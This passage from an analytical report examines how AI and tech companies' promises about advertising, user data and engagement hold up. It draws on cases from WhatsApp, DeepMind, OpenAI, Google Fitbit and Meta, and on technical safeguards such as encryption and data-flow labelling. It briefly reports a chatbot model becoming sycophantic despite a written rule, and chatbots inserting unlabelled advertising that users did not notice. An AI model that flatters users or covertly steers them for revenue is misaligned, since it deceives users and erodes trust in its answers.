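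*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test with twelve models and tried a simple defence, in which the user asks for a table comparing the options. A table makes it harder for the model to leave out the cheaper flight's price, and harder to praise the expensive flight once both prices are side by side. This is a good tip for anyone buying a flight, but it is a weaker protection for the public because it helps only people who already suspect that the advice might be biased, and they were the least likely to be fooled.

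Most users may not notice when a chatbot's answers contain advertising. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use chatbots, some of which worked advertisements into their answers. Participants had trouble noticing the advertisements and tended to rate answers with unlabelled ones more highly. When they learned about the advertising, they found it manipulative. A company that judged these chatbots by user ratings alone would have concluded that unlabelled advertising improved the product.

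### How an outsider could check

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that users can't tell whether a company has adjusted an answer to favour a product, because they can't see the training data or the fine-tuning. An auditor with many accounts could have a better chance of detecting such adjustments than one person reading a single answer.

The auditor might pick a company that is about to start advertising on ChatGPT, and ask thousands of shopping questions before and after the campaign begins. If the share of answers that recommend the company's products rises from 20 to 21 percent, the difference could easily be due to chance with 10,000 questions in each round, but this would be very unlikely with 100,000. The auditor would also have to track similar companies that didn't advertise, in case a model update had changed recommendations generally.

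A test like this would detect whether a sponsor had paid for more favorable answers, but not whether the model had become more inclined to discuss shopping with everyone, since all companies would benefit alike and subscribers who see no advertisements would get the same model. To detect that change, an auditor would need to see how OpenAI chooses between candidate models, and in particular whether the people choosing know how much revenue each one generates.

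## Organisational boundaries: promises, internal review, ownership and binding orders

An auditor who wanted to see how OpenAI chooses between candidate models would need the company's permission, which the company could later withdraw. Many boundaries around AI products also depend on the company they are supposed to restrain, so it helps to ask who can remove each one. A company can drop its own pledge or dissolve its own review board on its own, but it needs a hospital's agreement to change its contract with that hospital. If a court or regulator has made a commitment binding, only that court or regulator can release the company from it.

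The known cases only loosely fit the expectation that a boundary lasts longer when the company has less power to remove it. One reason is that several of the strongest boundaries have never been tested.

### WhatsApp's promises about advertising and data

Jan Koum and Brian Acton started the messaging service WhatsApp in 2009, after leaving Yahoo with a strong dislike of advertising. They charged users a dollar a year after a free first year. According to Fortune (2025), Koum kept a note from Acton taped to his desk that read "No Ads! No Games! No Gimmicks!" In a 2012 post that Gruber (2025) quotes, Koum objected that at every company that sells advertisements, a large part of the engineering team spends its days collecting and sorting people's personal data.

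Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. WhatsApp co-founder Jan Koum tried to calm users who feared that Facebook's advertisers would benefit from their data. He wrote that he would not have agreed to the sale if it meant changing WhatsApp's core policies, Netimperative reported.

In August 2016, WhatsApp published new terms that let Facebook link WhatsApp phone numbers to Facebook identities. Existing users had 30 days to refuse to let Facebook use their details for advertising, but new users could not refuse. Griffin (2016), in *WhatsApp data sharing with Facebook*, pointed out that Koum himself had explained what was wrong with such a decision in a post four years earlier. WhatsApp still carried no advertisements, so it had kept its pledge in the narrowest sense. But Facebook could now use WhatsApp users' data to improve the advertisements it showed them, which was much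 closer to what Koum had warned about.

The change also led to a fine from the European Commission, which had reviewed the purchase in 2014. Facebook had told the Commission that it could not automatically match people's accounts on the two services. The Commission found that the matching had already been technically possible and that Facebook staff knew it, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission fines Facebook €110 million for misleading or incorrect information*. The fine, imposed in May 2017, was €110 million, roughly 0.6 percent of what Facebook had agreed to pay for WhatsApp. Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, called it proportionate and a deterrent in the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017).

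The fine did not undo the purchase, as Advanced Television's *Facebook €110m fine for ‘misleading EU’ on Whatsapp deal* (2017) noted. It also did not forbid the matching, because Facebook had only made a factual claim about what it could do and had never formally promised not to do it. Data protection authorities had more effect on the practice, and under pressure from them Facebook paused its use of European WhatsApp data for advertising in November 2016.

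Acton left the company in 2017 and Koum in 2018. Facebook then planned to put advertisements in Status, the part of WhatsApp where people post disappearing photos and videos, but reportedly shelved the plan in early 2020. Advertisements were introduced there in June 2025, 13 years after Koum's post, and they do not appear among private messages.

The pledge against advertising therefore survived for 11 years under an owner that made nearly all its money from advertising, while the separation from Facebook's data lasted about two. Users would have noticed an advertisement on the first day, but using their phone numbers to improve advertisements elsewhere changed nothing they saw in WhatsApp. Concern for reputation seems to protect the parts of a promise that users can see much better than the parts they can't.

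### Pledges to keep assistants free of advertising

In February 2026, days before ChatGPT began showing advertisements, Anthropic pledged to keep them out of its competing assistant, Claude. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers and unrequested product placements. The company argued that even advertisements kept separate from the answers would give it an incentive to get people to use Claude for longer and return more often, although the most useful conversation may be short. It added that such incentives tend to grow once revenue targets depend on them.

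Anthropic's pledge allows the company to revisit it if needed, provided it is "transparent about our reasons for doing so". This is more honest than a "never" that nobody can enforce, but it promises users only an explanation. It doesn't give them a vote or guarantee them time to take their conversations elsewhere before a change.

The pledge also leaves room for other commercial motives. Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings from start to finish, and has not ruled out taking a commission on them. A company that earned 5 percent of every hotel booking would have some reason to make its assistant favour expensive hotels, even with no advertiser involved. Anthropic's safeguard is that the user, not a business, should start any such transaction. That would keep out unwanted sales pitches, but a commission could still influence which hotel Claude recommends.

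So far, keeping the pledge has cost Anthropic fairly little. It earns most of its money from businesses and developers, so it gives up less by refusing advertisements than OpenAI would with its huge number of free users. The pledge would face a real test if Anthropic had several hundred million free users and a disappointing year. Anthropic has kept the promise for ten months, but this is weak evidence that it will last, since WhatsApp had also kept its promise ten months after Koum's post.

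Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, began testing advertisements in late 2024 and had phased them out by February 2026 because its executives worried that people would start to doubt its answers. Giving up an existing business is somewhat better evidence of commitment than promising not to start one. But advertising had earned Perplexity very little, and nothing prevents it from trying again.

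### DeepMind's review panel and the patients' data

The London AI company DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, created a stronger check on itself than a pledge. In 2015 it began working with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS), on Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury. This sudden damage to the kidneys affects 13 to 18 percent of hospital patients and has few early symptoms. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood test results and did not use machine learning. It is relevant here because an AI company held sensitive data and had promised to keep that data from its parent.

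ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* quotes Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, as saying that DeepMind operated autonomously and promising that patient data would "at no stage" be linked to Google accounts, products or services. The public had reason to want reassurance. In July 2017, the British data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test the app.

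DeepMind set up an independent panel to review its health work. The members signed no confidentiality agreements, could hire outside experts at DeepMind's expense and had to publish an annual report. They commissioned a security review that found minor weaknesses, which DeepMind dealt with. After the panel criticised DeepMind's work with patients, the company greatly improved it.

The panel could only make recommendations, and DeepMind's head of applied AI, then Suleyman, had the final say on new members. In June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet, Google's parent company, told it to do something it had promised not to do. The panel urged the company to find ways to ensure that its public commitments would survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. Because a DeepMind project on breast cancer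 screening was going to use Google's cloud, the panel also asked what DeepMind meant by its website's assurance that data would "never be connected" to Google services.

Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* the owners' decision to move the Streams team to Google, which they hoped would help the app reach far more patients. Research Professional News reported that the panel would be wound up as a result. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, panel members had reportedly questioned how much information they were getting and whether DeepMind could stay independent. The company therefore removed the panel when its main question, DeepMind's independence, had become urgent.

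The hospitals were in a better position because their contracts limited what DeepMind could do with the data, and DeepMind could not transfer those contracts to Google without the hospitals' agreement. Digital Health's *Royal Free* (2018) reported that the Royal Free had insisted nothing would change without its consent. DeepMind (2019) said that it had given the hospitals time to ask questions and choose whether to continue, and the transfer took another ten months.

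Five of the six NHS organisations agreed, according to Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019). The exception, Yeovil District Hospital, said it did not need the Streams app, so we can learn little about privacy from its departure. Taunton and Somerset had already stopped using Streams but signed anyway. The Royal Free also moved the app to Google's cloud, partly so that another of its hospitals could use it.

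Suleyman's promise of autonomy had clearly failed, and Google's running of the app is hard to reconcile with his assurance that patient data would never be associated with a Google product. But there is no public evidence that Google linked patient records to people's Google accounts or used the records for advertising, which is what most people had feared. The contracts prohibited such uses, though that prohibition remains untested.

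The hospitals' consent also had limits. A hospital that refused would have lost a tool its nurses were using, and hospitals weren't obliged to ask their patients. Google shut Streams down in 2021, when only the Royal Free was still using it (Olsen, *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*).

Reviewers who can only advise have done no better elsewhere. OpenAI overruled its expert testers before the GPT-4o update, and at Crisis Text Line the board itself approved the deal with Loris. DeepMind's panel was more independent than either group and could warn the public about a risk, but it couldn't make the company wait.

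### Written rules for how a model behaves

OpenAI uses its Model Spec in training, and Anthropic uses a similar document, its constitution for Claude. The Model Spec rules out flattery and pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. In October 2025, OpenAI added that ChatGPT should support people's ties to the wider world, even when they treat it as a companion, and should not encourage them to depend on it emotionally.

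The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution covers reliance in more detail. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, where people return because the friend adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. Relying on Claude is fine if the person would approve of it on reflection. For example, a programmer who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but one who has said she wants to improve would be better served by an explanation. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while also caring whether the person has other people to turn to.

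This standard is much better than counting visits because it distinguishes people who return because the system is useful from people who were induced to return. It is also harder to apply, since the model often has to guess what a stranger would approve of on reflection.

Both documents mainly cover what the model does in a conversation. They do little to restrict notifications, prices, or the measure a product team uses to choose between two acceptable models, so a company could follow its document fully and still release whichever version brought the most people back. The company can also rewrite the document whenever it likes, and a written rule can fail while still in force, as the rule against sycophancy did.

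The most convincing evidence that these rules constrain decisions would be a company holding back a model because the model broke a written rule, even though users liked it and it raised return visits in an A/B test. Such a case may well exist, but no company has described one in detail. OpenAI has promised to block launches over bad behaviour, so it would have good reason to publish one.

Weaker evidence would be easier to produce. A company could publish how well each new model follows its rules on flattery and dependence, including models that do worse than their predecessors. Outsiders can also compare the dates of rule changes and product launches, because OpenAI publishes successive versions of its Model Spec. If OpenAI relaxed its rule on emotional dependence in March and launched a romantic companion in April, that would suggest it had changed the rule to fit the product. Delaying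 or redesigning the companion while keeping the rule would suggest that the rule had some influence on product decisions.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and the 2025 restructuring

An ownership structure can affect decisions that a document about model behaviour cannot, because whoever appoints the directors can influence everything the company does. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a business that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The cap for the earliest investors was 100 times their investment. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the business.

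The board tried to use that control in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. The board had kept its legal power throughout, but could not use it without risking the company's collapse.

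In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, had the power to challenge it. After talks with them and much public criticism, OpenAI dropped this part of the plan in May 2025. This is one of the clearer cases of a boundary holding, because the company wanted to remove a restraint and could not do so alone.

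OpenAI completed a different restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27 percent. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

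Critics see this as weaker protection. The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps in return for about a quarter of the shares and the right to more if the company's value rises steeply. Investors' returns are no longer capped, so they have more reason to press for profit. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so any decision to overrule the company would have to come mostly from members of its own board.

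OpenAI's defenders argue that the protection is now stronger. The old caps were a private arrangement that the company could renegotiate with its investors. The new structure comes with written commitments to two attorneys general, who can go to court to enforce them. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A committee of the Foundation can also stop the release of a model.

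The defenders have a good case about dangerous models, but the strongest commitments concern safety and security, so they do less to prevent purpose drift. They would clearly cover a model that could help someone make a weapon, but probably not a decision to favour the model that brings more people back, or to choose advertisements based on old chats, unless the harm to users became serious enough to count as a safety problem. On ordinary commercial questions, the directors may weigh the mission against revenue, and outsiders will rarely find out how they did it.

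OpenAI began showing advertisements a little over three months after the restructuring, and there is no public record of any objection from the Foundation. Its directors may have concluded that advertising serves the mission by paying for free access, a defensible view. OpenAI's planned stock market listing will put more pressure on them. New shareholders won't be able to vote the directors out as long as the Foundation appoints them, but they can sell their shares whenever the mission seems to be costing them money.

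### Google's commitments on Fitbit data

In 2020 Google wanted to pay $2.1 billion for Fitbit, whose wristbands record steps, sleep and heart rate. The European Commission feared that the data would strengthen Google's advertising business. It approved the purchase only on binding conditions about what Google would do, whereas with Facebook it had relied on a factual claim about what the company was able to do.

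Google committed not to use health and wellness data from Fitbit users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) for advertising. The commitment covers location data and anything users enter by hand, according to the European Commission (2020). Google must also keep this data in a "data silo", separate from any data it uses for advertising. The commitments last ten years, and the Commission can extend the one on advertising by up to ten more, according to EU Reporter.

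An outside trustee checks whether Google complies. It can inspect the company's records and systems, question its staff, and share its reports with the Irish Data Protection Commission. The European Commission approved the London branch of ING Bank as trustee in January 2021, according to its *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660*. DeepMind's panel also had broad access, but ignoring its findings was less risky than ignoring a trustee's, because a company that breaks a commitment like Google's risks a large fine.

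Regulators disagree about whether this kind of boundary is worth having. Competition authorities generally prefer permanent fixes, such as making a company sell part of its business, because nobody has to monitor the company afterwards. Linklaters' *Google closes its acquisition of Fitbit following European Commission conditional clearance* warned that these commitments would need constant monitoring and that any problems remaining when they expired would have no remedy. It also noted that the Commission had never accepted a data silo before. Australia's competition authority rejected a similar offer from Google in December 2020, partly because it doubted that anyone could monitor and enforce the commitments there.

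Nobody has publicly reported a breach. This is stronger evidence of compliance than it would be for an ordinary pledge, because the trustee has had access to Google's systems for nearly six years. But the trustee's reports are confidential, so the public would probably not hear about a small violation that Google corrected.

It is also unclear how much Google's binding commitment to the European Commission has added. When Google announced the Fitbit purchase in 2019, it promised not to use Fitbit health data for its advertisements anywhere. There is no known breach in the United States either, which the commitment does not cover. Meta, by contrast, began using chats for advertising in some countries but not others, depending on their laws. Google may never have much wanted to use the data for advertising, or it may have found it easier to follow one rule everywhere. Its practices in Europe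 and the United States may start to differ if the European commitment ends in the early 2030s.

The commitment is also narrow. Google has since added a health coach based on its Gemini AI models to the Fitbit app. Using someone's sleep data to coach them may be a good use of it, but a ban on advertising does not settle whether it is, or prevent the coach from encouraging people to open the app more often than they need to.

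A regulator can also release a company from a binding commitment that it decides is no longer needed. In October 2025 the CMA (2025), Britain's competition authority, released Google from commitments about its Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools for replacing the cookies that track people across websites. The release was reasonable because Google had given up its plan to remove those cookies. Still, users who rely on a binding commitment depend on the regulator to keep it in force.

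### Limits on engagement in Meta's settlement

Most of these boundaries concern data, advertising or control of a company, but Meta's August 2026 settlement with American states limits engagement itself. The states had accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to make children and teenagers use them compulsively, and of misleading families about the risks. The trial began on 18 August, according to the California Attorney General. Eight days later, a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, signed a judgment that both sides had agreed to (PPC Land, 2026).

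By default, teenagers will be limited to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram. They will not be able to use either app between midnight and 6 a.m., and will get no push notifications from either between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m., when most are at school. Meta must also check ages and hide like counts by default. According to Meta (2026), teenagers cannot turn off the daily limit, and only a parent can lift the overnight block.

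A teenager who runs out of time on Instagram can switch to TikTok. No company can solve this problem alone, so the settlement ties part of Meta's payment to what its competitors do. Meta will pay 70 percent of the settlement, about $12.7 billion, over ten years whatever happens. It will pay the rest, around $5 billion, only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube adopt similar measures, including a limit of one hour a day per app, and the larger platforms agree to comparable payments, according to The Star's *What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026).

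This gives Meta mixed motives. If TikTok and YouTube adopted the same measures, as Meta has publicly urged, Meta would lose fewer users to them but owe about $5 billion more. Meta can easily afford the guaranteed payments, which are roughly $1.3 billion a year against 2025 revenue of about $200 billion, so the product changes may matter more to it than the money.

A time limit has the great advantage of being checkable. A regulator can test whether a 15-year-old's account stops working after two hours, but would struggle to test a promise of "healthy engagement". However, the limit cannot ensure that those two hours are good for the teenager, and Meta is still free to make them as absorbing as it can. In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the privacy group EPIC complained that more was needed to deal with the data practices behind the harm.

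The eight states that sued OpenAI in October could seek similar limits for chatbots. These would suit a companion app fairly well, but a fixed daily limit on a general assistant might cut off a pupil mid-essay. Rules about particular features, such as messages meant to stop someone from leaving, would probably fit better.

Meta has until late February 2027 to make the product changes, so this boundary is untested. If Meta complies, its response to the lost usage will be the interesting evidence, since a team that can no longer increase teenagers' hours may look for growth in areas the judgment doesn't cover.

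### Does it matter who can remove a boundary?

| Boundary | Who can remove or change it | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's separation from Facebook's data | The company | Failed in 2016; use for advertising paused in Europe |
| WhatsApp's pledge against advertising | The company | Failed in 2025 |
| DeepMind's autonomy and review panel | The company and its owner | Failed in 2018 |
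| Model Spec rule against sycophancy | The company | Failed in April 2025, partly repaired |
| Anthropic's pledge against advertising | The company | Untested |
| Hospitals' limits on Streams data | The company with the hospitals' consent | Untested; no known breach |
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | The company, if two attorneys general do not object | Held in May 2025, then changed form |
| Twitter's 2011 order on users' data | The FTC | Failed, and led to a $150 million penalty |
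| Google's Fitbit commitments | The European Commission | Untested; no known breach |
| Meta's limits for teenagers | The court | Untested |

Every tested boundary that a company could remove alone failed, and the only one that clearly held could not be removed unless outsiders agreed. This is what one would expect, but the evidence on binding orders is poor. Of the three orders, only Twitter's is known to have been tested, and it failed. Ten cases of different ages and kinds can't support much of a ranking of these boundaries.

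The comparison is also biased against binding orders, because regulators impose them mostly on companies that have already misbehaved or have a strong motive to. Orders might therefore do more good than pledges even if both failed equally often.

Who can remove a boundary seems to affect how it ends. DeepMind needed only an announcement to move its health team and wind up the panel. Google needed the hospitals' agreement, which took ten months to get. OpenAI negotiated with two attorneys general and ended up with a different structure from the one it had proposed. Requiring outside consent gives people time to object, though it may not stop a change.

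### Why failures dominate the published cases

Kept promises rarely make the news, so published cases can make broken promises look much more common than they are. Suppose 100 companies come under pressure to break a promise to their users, and 80 keep it. If the press reports half of the 20 failures but only one in 20 of the successes, a researcher who collects the published cases will find ten failures and four successes. The failure rate in that sample is 71 percent, although the true rate is 20 percent.

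The size of the effect is unknown because the numbers are invented, but its direction is fairly clear. WhatsApp is in this section because its promise failed conspicuously after a $19 billion sale. Hundreds of small software companies have probably kept similar promises without anyone writing about them.

Some failures also stay hidden for years, as Twitter's use of security phone numbers did, which has the opposite effect. A company whose product managers quietly prefer the model that brings people back may never have to explain that choice. Visible promises are therefore likely to be overrepresented among known failures, and promises about training or data underrepresented.

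Violations of some kinds of boundary are also easier to discover than others. An order with a trustee, a court and a list of duties gives outsiders many ways to notice a violation. Hardly anything would count as breaking a vague promise to put users first, so outsiders have almost no way to notice if a company breaks it. Judging by known failures alone could therefore make the vague promise look safer.

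A fairer test would start with promises instead of scandals, so that it included cases in which nothing happened. A researcher could list every public commitment that AI companies made about advertising, engagement and conversation data in 2026, record who could remove each one, and check them all every year until 2031. To learn which companies had been tempted, the researcher would also have to persuade some of them to describe the uses they considered and turned down.

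## Technical boundaries: encryption, local processing and purpose checks on data

Suppose the maker of a homework assistant promises not to use pupils' questions for advertising. It could keep the questions on its own servers, with a label that stops the advertising software from reading them, or it could design the assistant so that the questions never leave the pupil's tablet. Both designs keep the questions from the advertising team today. But if the company changes its mind under the first design, an engineer can edit the label in an afternoon. Under the second, the company would have to write a new version of the app, get it onto millions of tablets and risk someone examining what it sends.

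Some technical boundaries make a new use impossible unless the company rebuilds the system, while others record or block it under a rule that the company can edit. The difference is only one of degree, since a determined company can rebuild almost anything. But rebuilding takes time and involves many people, and outsiders are more likely to notice it than a change to a rule.

### How encryption keeps message text from Meta

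WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption in April 2016. Each phone creates a public key, which WhatsApp's servers give to other users, and a private key, which stays on the phone. Two phones use these keys to work out shared secrets and encrypt every message with a fresh key. The servers pass on encrypted messages that Meta has no key to decrypt.

Encryption doesn't hide who writes to whom, or when. Meta (2025) says it processes data from its messaging apps, such as delivery times, to improve performance and detect abuse.

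Courts tested the encryption most clearly in May and July 2016, when Brazilian judges had WhatsApp blocked across the country because it had not handed over messages in criminal investigations. The company said it could not. Commercial pressure is harder to document, but Meta's use of AI chats for advertising suggests that it would find private messages valuable too. When Meta brought advertisements to WhatsApp in 2025, it chose them using details such as a person's city and language, without the text of private messages. The encryption has so far remained in place, although WhatsApp has abandoned its promises about advertising and data sharing.

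Meta still writes the app and could release a version that copies each message before encrypting it. Security researchers reverse-engineer the app, so copying messages would be riskier for Meta than linking phone numbers on a server, which outsiders can't inspect.

### Sealed servers for AI

End-to-end encryption protects a message from everyone except the people or machines at its two ends. When someone writes to Meta AI, Meta's server is one of the ends, and it has to read the message to answer it. The encryption therefore doesn't protect the message from Meta, even when it works as designed.

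Phones are still too weak to run large models, and homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, is still far too slow for them. Apple therefore needs access to unencrypted data to offer features that use these models, according to *PCC* (2024), an assessment of Apple's system by the outside security firm Trail of Bits.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system in which Apple's servers handle requests too demanding for an iPhone while keeping the data from everyone but the user. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) points out that the system is meant to keep data even from Apple engineers who are logged in to fix a fault. Apple publishes the software that its servers run, and an iPhone sends data only to a server that can prove cryptographically that it is running a published version. Apple could still write a version that keeps users'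 requests, but it would have to publish that version before any iPhone would send data to a server running it.

Meta built a similar system, Private Processing, for WhatsApp features such as summaries of unread messages. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot look into. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Launches Private Processing* (2025) explains how a request travels:

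1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a real WhatsApp app without identifying the user.
2. It connects to Meta through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta.
3. It opens an encrypted session with the sealed environment and sends the request under a temporary key.
4. The environment processes the messages and does not retain them, so a later intruder has nothing to recover.

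According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), these features must be optional, and people can stop others in a chat from passing their messages to the AI. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that Meta has since used the system to offer private conversations with its assistant. But Meta decides which features run on sealed servers, and ordinary conversations with Meta AI don't get this protection automatically.

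Users also have to trust the chips. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from AMD and Intel processors of this kind. The company that runs the data centre already has that access, though an outsider would struggle to get it. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that some of the company's AI workloads will run on Google Cloud, which extends this trust beyond Apple. Private Cloud Compute had previously run only in Apple's own data centres.

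No AI system that processes private messages can be free of risk, as Warmenhoven, a security specialist quoted in CyberInsider's *WhatsApp unveils Private Processing AI system that offloads message data*, argues. But sealed servers are a large improvement on ordinary servers, which are the alternative for most people. On an ordinary server, an employee with the right permissions can read the chats, and a manager can find a new use for them.

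### Exposure notification and TraceTogether

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, governments wanted phones to record who had been near whom, so that they could warn people exposed to the virus. These records would also interest the police, employers and jealous spouses.

Apple and Google designed a system that kept the records on phones. Each phone broadcast a random-looking code over Bluetooth, changed it every 10 to 20 minutes and stored the codes it heard from nearby phones for two weeks. Users who tested positive could choose to upload the keys that had generated their codes. Everyone else's phone downloaded those keys and checked for a match with the codes it had stored. The health authority never learned who had met whom, so it had no list of contacts to hand over.

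TraceTogether, which Singapore launched in March 2020, also kept encounters on the phone until the user uploaded them. But the health ministry issued the codes and held the key that turned them back into phone numbers, so that its contact tracers could call the people at risk after an upload.

A minister had said that the data was purely for contact tracing. In January 2021, when more than three-quarters of residents had joined, the government told parliament that the police could obtain the data under the ordinary criminal procedure law and had already done so in a murder case. After public anger, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, which still went beyond the purpose the minister had stated.

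With the Apple and Google system, police who seized a phone would have found codes they could not interpret without the keys from other phones. If they had seized two suspects' phones, they might have shown that the two had met, but the health authority could not have given them a list of everyone a suspect had been near.

Germany's official warning app used the Apple and Google design, but many restaurants used a separate app called Luca, which encrypted guests' contact details and released them when a health office and a venue both took part. In late 2021, police in Mainz who were investigating a death got the local health office to request the data, and traced 21 possible witnesses. Prosecutors later apologised, because the law did not allow this use of the data. Luca's encryption worked as intended, but the people who held the keys could use them for another purpose.

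In all these cases the pressure came from the state, not from commerce. A court order is harder to refuse than a sales target, which makes the Apple and Google design look strong. But neither company stood to earn revenue from a new use of the codes, so the episode is weak evidence of how long such a design would last if it limited profits. Health officials in several countries also complained that the design kept them from seeing how the disease was spreading through contacts, which a central record would have shown.

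### Legalease and Grok at Bing

Most companies want to keep using the data they hold, and look for ways to allow some uses and prevent others. *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems*, by Sen, Guha and colleagues, describes an early attempt at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Lawyers wrote the privacy policy, specialists called privacy champions interpreted it for each product, and auditors occasionally asked programmers whether they were following it, a check that could take weeks of meetings.

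The researchers created a language called Legalease, in which a privacy champion could write a policy as nested permissions and prohibitions. This is the rule that advertising may not use a full IP address, the number that identifies a device's internet connection:

```
DENY DataType IPAddress UseForPurpose Advertising
EXCEPT
  ALLOW DataType IPAddress:Truncated
```

The exception lets advertising use an address with its last part removed, which still gives a rough location. Twelve Microsoft employees, most of them privacy champions with little programming experience, spent an average of 2.4 minutes on a page of instructions and then translated nine policy clauses. Their answers averaged 4.65 out of 5 for correctness.

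A second tool, Grok (unrelated to the later chatbot), worked out where the data went. It read the records of about 77,000 data-processing jobs a day and mapped which job had read and written which columns of data. It inferred each column's likely contents from its name, for example that "ClientIP" held IP addresses. Some names are misleading, such as "emailResponseRate" for a column with no email addresses, so someone spent a week compiling patterns and exceptions. Checking the results with just 12 teams then allowed Grok to label 60 percent of the map with high confidence. Five people set up the whole system, which could test weeks of data use against Bing's full policy in ten minutes.

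Grok labeled purposes less reliably. It labeled a job run by the anti-abuse team as abuse detection, which could have been wrong if the team had quietly done some work for advertising. Sen and colleagues gave such labels low confidence. They acknowledge that the system offers only weak guarantees against programmers who deliberately mislabel data, and that it can't detect sensitive facts inferred from harmless-looking ones unless someone labels them.

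The system also did not block anything. It listed possible violations, most likely first, for people to investigate. It was good at finding mistakes at a company that wanted to keep its promises.

### Facebook's ink in the lake

A company that cannot trace its data may break a promise without anyone deciding to. In a 2021 internal document that Motherboard obtained, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising and business team warned that this was a serious risk. They compared users' data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, and asked how anyone could get it back into the bottle. They wrote that the company could not confidently make commitments such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose."

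Facebook replied that the document left out its extensive processes and controls, and so did not show that it was breaking the law. Its representatives gave the example of a flag that travels with a user's data and marks it as off limits for certain advertising. But they accepted that the company lacked technical control over some of its data. The engineers were arguing for a large investment, which gave them a reason to describe the problem starkly. Still, they were well placed to know, and the company conceded much of their point.

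### How Policy Zones labels data and blocks flows

The company, now called Meta, has since described a system called Policy Zones that blocks forbidden uses while programs are running. Meta (2024) explains it with an imaginary rule that banana data may be used for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread:

1. Engineers find where banana data enters the company's systems and attach a label to it. The label refers to a list of permitted purposes.
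2. Software traces where the data goes next, such as into another table or a log.
3. Engineers deal with each flow. If the use is permitted, they label the destination too. If it isn't, they block it. If no banana data really passes through, they mark the flow as harmless.
4. During this work, the system only records violations. Once engineers have dealt with them all, they switch it to enforcement, and it blocks any new flow that breaks the rule.

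The labels spread because data derived from a restricted source must carry restrictions at least as strict as the source's. If a programmer creates a table of how many messages each user sent yesterday, the table inherits the label of the message records. In Meta's data warehouse, software examines each query before it runs, works out what data the query will read and write, and checks the labels. It does this for tens of millions of data flows a day.

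Labels also carry over from data to the AI models trained on it. In Meta's example, a spam filter trained on delivery records carries the same label as the records. The label should prevent an engineer from reusing the filter for a forbidden purpose.

Unlike Grok, Policy Zones can prevent violations, but it has gaps. Some programs are too opaque for it to follow, so Meta still keeps their data separate. Users can override an automatic label when they set up a training job. Labels also have to be removable, because otherwise almost everything derived from message data would end up restricted. Meta allows removal after, for example, certain privacy-preserving transformations or an expert review. A long series of reasonable exemptions could release a lot of data without anyone changing the original rule, much as small steps produce function creep.

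Meta also controls the list of permitted purposes. The company limits who can create or remove a label, which protects the data from a careless engineer or an impatient team. But if Meta's leaders decided to allow the data to be used for advertising, staff would change the list, and the software would enforce the new rule as reliably as the old one.

Nearly everything publicly known about Policy Zones comes from Meta's engineers, who have not published how often it misses a violation. The system probably makes Meta much better at keeping a promise it wants to keep, but outsiders would have more assurance if a regulator or trustee had to approve changes to the permitted purposes.

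### What makes an action serve a purpose

Both Legalease and Policy Zones rely on someone to say what a program is for. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) tries to define purpose precisely. Under its definition, an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan that is best for achieving that purpose.

They use a standard model of planning called a Markov decision process. It consists of the situations someone can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each new situation, and a score for how well the action serves the purpose. Later scores count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The best plan maximises the expected value of

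r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the score for the first action, r₁ for the second and so on. The definition also rules out redundant actions, which a planner could drop without losing anything.

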